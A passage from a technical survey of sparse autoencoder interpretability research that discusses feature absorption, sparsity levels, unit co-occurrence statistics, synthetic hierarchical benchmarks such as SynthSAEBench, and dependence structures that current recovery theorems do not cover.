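A penalty on total activity favors the second dictionary. If columns must have length 1, the child's unit needs an activation of √2, but average total activity is still lower, at 0.27. Chanin and colleagues prove that total activity falls steadily as more of the parent's direction moves into the child's column, so gradient descent can move from the true dictionary to the absorbed one without the loss rising along the way. They also found absorption in SAEs with a fixed number of active units, which have no such penalty but where absorption frees a unit for another feature.

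They also trained an SAE with four units on four simulated features with the frequencies above. It recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with the most frequent one, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

Absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy. When the child occurred without its parent in 5 percent of cases, the parent's unit activated at 0.67 on samples with both features and at 1 on samples with the parent alone. Such a pair meets Peng and colleagues' basic condition on co-occurrence with ρ = 0.05, and the true dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly. Its training loss is higher than that of a dictionary with absorption only because of the sparsity penalty, which their theorem leaves out.

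Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in language models by looking for words whose first letter a linear classifier could identify from the model's activations even though the SAE's unit for that letter was inactive. They counted a case as absorption if switching off a single other unit, aligned with the classifier's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The true rates are probably higher than those measured, since the measure excludes cases where the letter's unit is only weakened or where several units share the absorbed direction.

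The measure fails in late layers, where the model has already copied the letter information to another position in the text. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains how a later benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues avoids this problem by calculating each unit's contribution to the classifier directly. The rate is higher in wider SAEs, but parents returned at 131,072 units in Peng and colleagues' tests, possibly because their largest SAEs also had more active units per text.

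### Too few active units

An SAE with too few active units can fail even without a hierarchy or a penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) simulated 50 features with orthogonal directions in 100 dimensions. The feature frequencies declined evenly from 0.345 to 0.05, and a random correlation matrix linked the features. The paper reports an average of 11 active features, although the listed frequencies add up to about 10.

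An SAE with an average of 11 active units learned the true features exactly. With 5, every unit mixed its feature with correlated features. With 18, some units were mixtures but many were correct. At 5 active units, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one with the true dictionary had an error of 4.88, so choosing the SAE with the lower reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

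The linked pair from example (b) shows where the advantage comes from. Take orthonormal columns and active coefficients of 1, allow only one active unit per sample, and ignore bias terms and all other features. If both learned columns tilt toward each other by an angle φ, the average squared error is

p [ 2(1 − c) sin²φ + c(1 − sin 2φ) ].

The first term is the cost of the tilt when one feature occurs alone. The second is the error when both occur, which the tilt reduces. The total is smallest when

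tan 2φ = c/(1 − c).

This gives a tilt of 3 degrees at c = 0.1 and 22.5 degrees at c = 0.5. The tilt is zero only if the two features never occur together, so capping co-occurrence at any level above zero would not prevent a tilt away from the true columns.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error when the number of active units is too low. In a smaller simulation where two features were active on average, they started an SAE at the true dictionary but allowed it only 1.8 active units. Training moved the SAE away from that dictionary, and the learned direction for a feature gained positive components of features that tended to occur with it and negative components of features that tended not to.

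Correcting the number of active units later helps only if it started too high. An SAE that started with 20 active units and came down to 11 learned the true features, but one that started with 2 and went up to 11 kept many mixtures of features.

On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, SAEs with about 33,000 units detected known concepts best with around 200 active units. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100. The true number of active features is unknown, so this doesn't prove that the public SAEs are too sparse, but it suggests that the assumption k = K in Peng and colleagues' theorems often fails in practice.

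### How often units occur together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) compared how often pairs of SAE units were active on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b with the rate expected if the units were independent. The ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence varied more across pairs than independence would predict. Many pairs occurred together less often than expected and some more often, and a small fraction of units formed clusters. Both the excess variation and the clusters shrank as the GPT-2 SAEs grew from 768 to 49,152 units.

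In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) measured the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two units' on-off patterns. If both units are active with frequency p, and c is the probability that one is active given that the other is, the coefficient equals (c − p)/(1 − p), or roughly c when both are rare. Its mean absolute value was 0.00227 over all 209 million pairs in an SAE with 20,480 units for GPT-2 large.

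Such a small average is weak evidence about whether the theorems' conditions hold, because those conditions limit the most dependent pairs. For instance, Chen and colleagues require the largest conditional co-occurrence to be well below 1/√m, which is 0.7 percent for 20,480 features. The parent and child in example (c) have a phi coefficient of 0.71. Even a hierarchy in which every one of the 20,480 units had one such parent would add only 0.00007 to the average, about 3 percent of the measured value.

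Small samples can also make rare pairs of features look mutually exclusive. Two independent features that each occur with frequency 0.002 would occur together about 8 times in 2 million tokens and 40 times in 10 million. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) counted pairs of units from adjacent layers that were active together at most ten times. For one pair of layers, these made up at least 96 percent of all pairs in 2 million tokens but only 86 percent in 10 million.

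### Why units are a poor guide to features

Even a perfect count of unit activations would not measure how often the true features co-occur. In the absorption example above, the child feature never occurs without its parent, but after full absorption their units are never active together. The conditional co-occurrence from child to parent is 1 for the features and 0 for the units, so the units satisfy every upper limit on co-occurrence that the features violate. Units in wider SAEs are more independent, which Clarke and colleagues consider reassuring, but absorption could produce the same trend because it is also more common in wider SAEs.

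Training can also create co-occurrence. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) studied SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINO. About 1,700 units for CLIP and 700 for DINO were active together with their closest sibling in more than half of the cases where at least one of the two was active. If the two units are equally frequent, each is active in more than 2/3 of the cases where the other is. Such a pair could represent two features that occur together, or one feature that the SAE has stored twice.

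Levinson tested the influence of training directly by training an SAE on the same model and data with an extra penalty on columns that a small second SAE could easily reconstruct. The mean phi coefficient fell by 7.5 percent, to about 0.00210. The model's true features can't have changed, so the difference must come from training. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because four other SAEs without the penalty averaged 0.00215, and compared with those the reduction is only about 2 percent.

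Some theorems, such as Chen and colleagues' training theorem with its random Gaussian columns, also assume that which features occur together is unrelated to their directions. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that units with similar columns have higher phi coefficients, especially in the later of the two layers it compared. If true features follow this pattern, features that often occur together are also harder to tell apart.

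### Synthetic data with a known hierarchy

Simulations avoid these problems because the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of which are active per sample. Of these features, 10,880 form 128 four-level trees, in which each feature above the lowest level has four children. A child is active only if its parent is, no two siblings are active together, and a child's coefficient grows with its parent's. Features in general also have weaker, random correlations with each other.

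The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 units on 200 million samples. The best type, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 for activation recovery. In this type, the first 128 units, the first 512 and the first 2,048 must each reconstruct the data on their own. Linear classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. This shows that the SAEs miss some of the information present in the data, although the comparison is not exact because the SAE score covers whichever features its units happen to match.

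It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the hierarchy, because the SAEs also had only a quarter as many units as features, and the directions overlapped. A version with deeper trees produced the same ranking of methods, but no test removed the hierarchy altogether.

Stronger random correlations lowered the F1 score only slightly, but the benchmark's formula implies that these correlations are always weak. In the standard version, a typical positively correlated pair of features, each with frequency 0.002, has a lift of about 1.6. The test raised the correlation setting to as much as two and a half times the standard value, but the formula scales down correlations that become too large, which keeps the typical lift near 2. By comparison, a parent feature of the same frequency has a lift of 500 with each of its children.

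The recovery theorems of Peng and colleagues do not cover the benchmark. By design, each of the 12,288 features beyond the 4,096 most frequent is active in at least 0.05 percent of samples, so together they contribute an average of at least six active features per sample. The theorems require a feature's frequency to exceed a multiple of this total, but no feature has a frequency above 0.4, so none meets the condition. The SAEs still recover far more than the theorems guarantee.

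SAEs that choose their active units one at a time reconstructed the data best but matched the true features poorly, so low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE has recovered those features. This result does not contradict the theorems, which give no guarantees for such data.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to check whether common SAE quality measures reflect true recovery, which it scores separately for directions and activations. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made coefficients more variable, SAEs recovered directions better but activations worse, because weak activations became hard to distinguish from overlap with other features.

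### Dependence that no theorem covers

Some kinds of dependence in language satisfy none of the conditions discussed so far. The evidence for them comes from SAE units, so it remains a conjecture that the true features behave the same way.

Peng and colleagues' theorem for families covers only two levels. Its argument may extend to longer chains, such as music, jazz and Coltrane, but nobody has published a proof. Samples that contain Coltrane have all three features in common, those that contain jazz have two, and those that contain music have one, so comparing these groups would isolate each feature in turn.

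**More than one parent.** The same theorem assigns each child to a single family. Levinson describes an earlier experiment by Bussmann and colleagues in which the column of an "Einstein" unit decomposed into directions for scientist, German and famous person. The experiment measured only that unit's direction, so it is a guess that the model has an Einstein feature with three parents. If it does, the child's direction is more ambiguous than with one parent, because a learned dictionary could subtract any amount of each parent's direction from the child's column. With orthogonal columns, subtracting each of the three parents once leaves an inner product of 0.5 with the child's true direction, compared with 0.71 for a single parent.

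**Several children at once.** Clarke and colleagues found units for "some of" and "all of" that were both active on phrases such as "many of". If these are children of a feature for quantity, they break the requirement that an active family contains exactly one active child. Such families may also tempt an SAE to merge the children. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when one shared direction becomes cheaper than a separate unit for each of q active children, given a penalty on the number of active units. The penalty per unit must exceed

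α² q/(q − 1),

where α measures how much the children differ from their shared direction. The formula follows if merging leaves an error of α² per child, since it saves q − 1 units. The threshold is 2α² for two children and about 1.1α² for ten. Zhang also calls this absorption, but here the children disappear into the parent, the reverse of what happened to "starts with S".

**Correlated magnitudes.** In the same cluster, the relative strength of the two units changed gradually as the text moved from "many of" to "almost all of". The theorem for families requires every combination of coefficients to be possible. Suppose instead that a child's coefficient is never more than 1.25 times its parent's. The child's column can then absorb 0.8 of the parent's direction without any reconstruction error, because the parent's remaining coefficient never becomes negative. When the two coefficients are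 equal, the parent's unit keeps only a fifth of its activation and is easy to miss. SynthSAEBench includes a similar link between parent and child, but it is unknown how common such links are in language models.

**Features active on most inputs.** The clustering theorems require all frequencies to be of order k/m, and Ruetz and Schnass allow frequencies of at most about 1/6. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies units that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens. When the researchers removed the directions these units span from the model's activations and trained new SAEs, the units did not reappear, which suggests that they reflect something in the model rather than a flaw in training. Peng and colleagues' basic condition can hold when a feature is active in half of all samples. But a feature that is almost always active leaves only a tiny ρ for its pair with every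 other feature, so a single such feature can weaken the guarantee for the whole dictionary.
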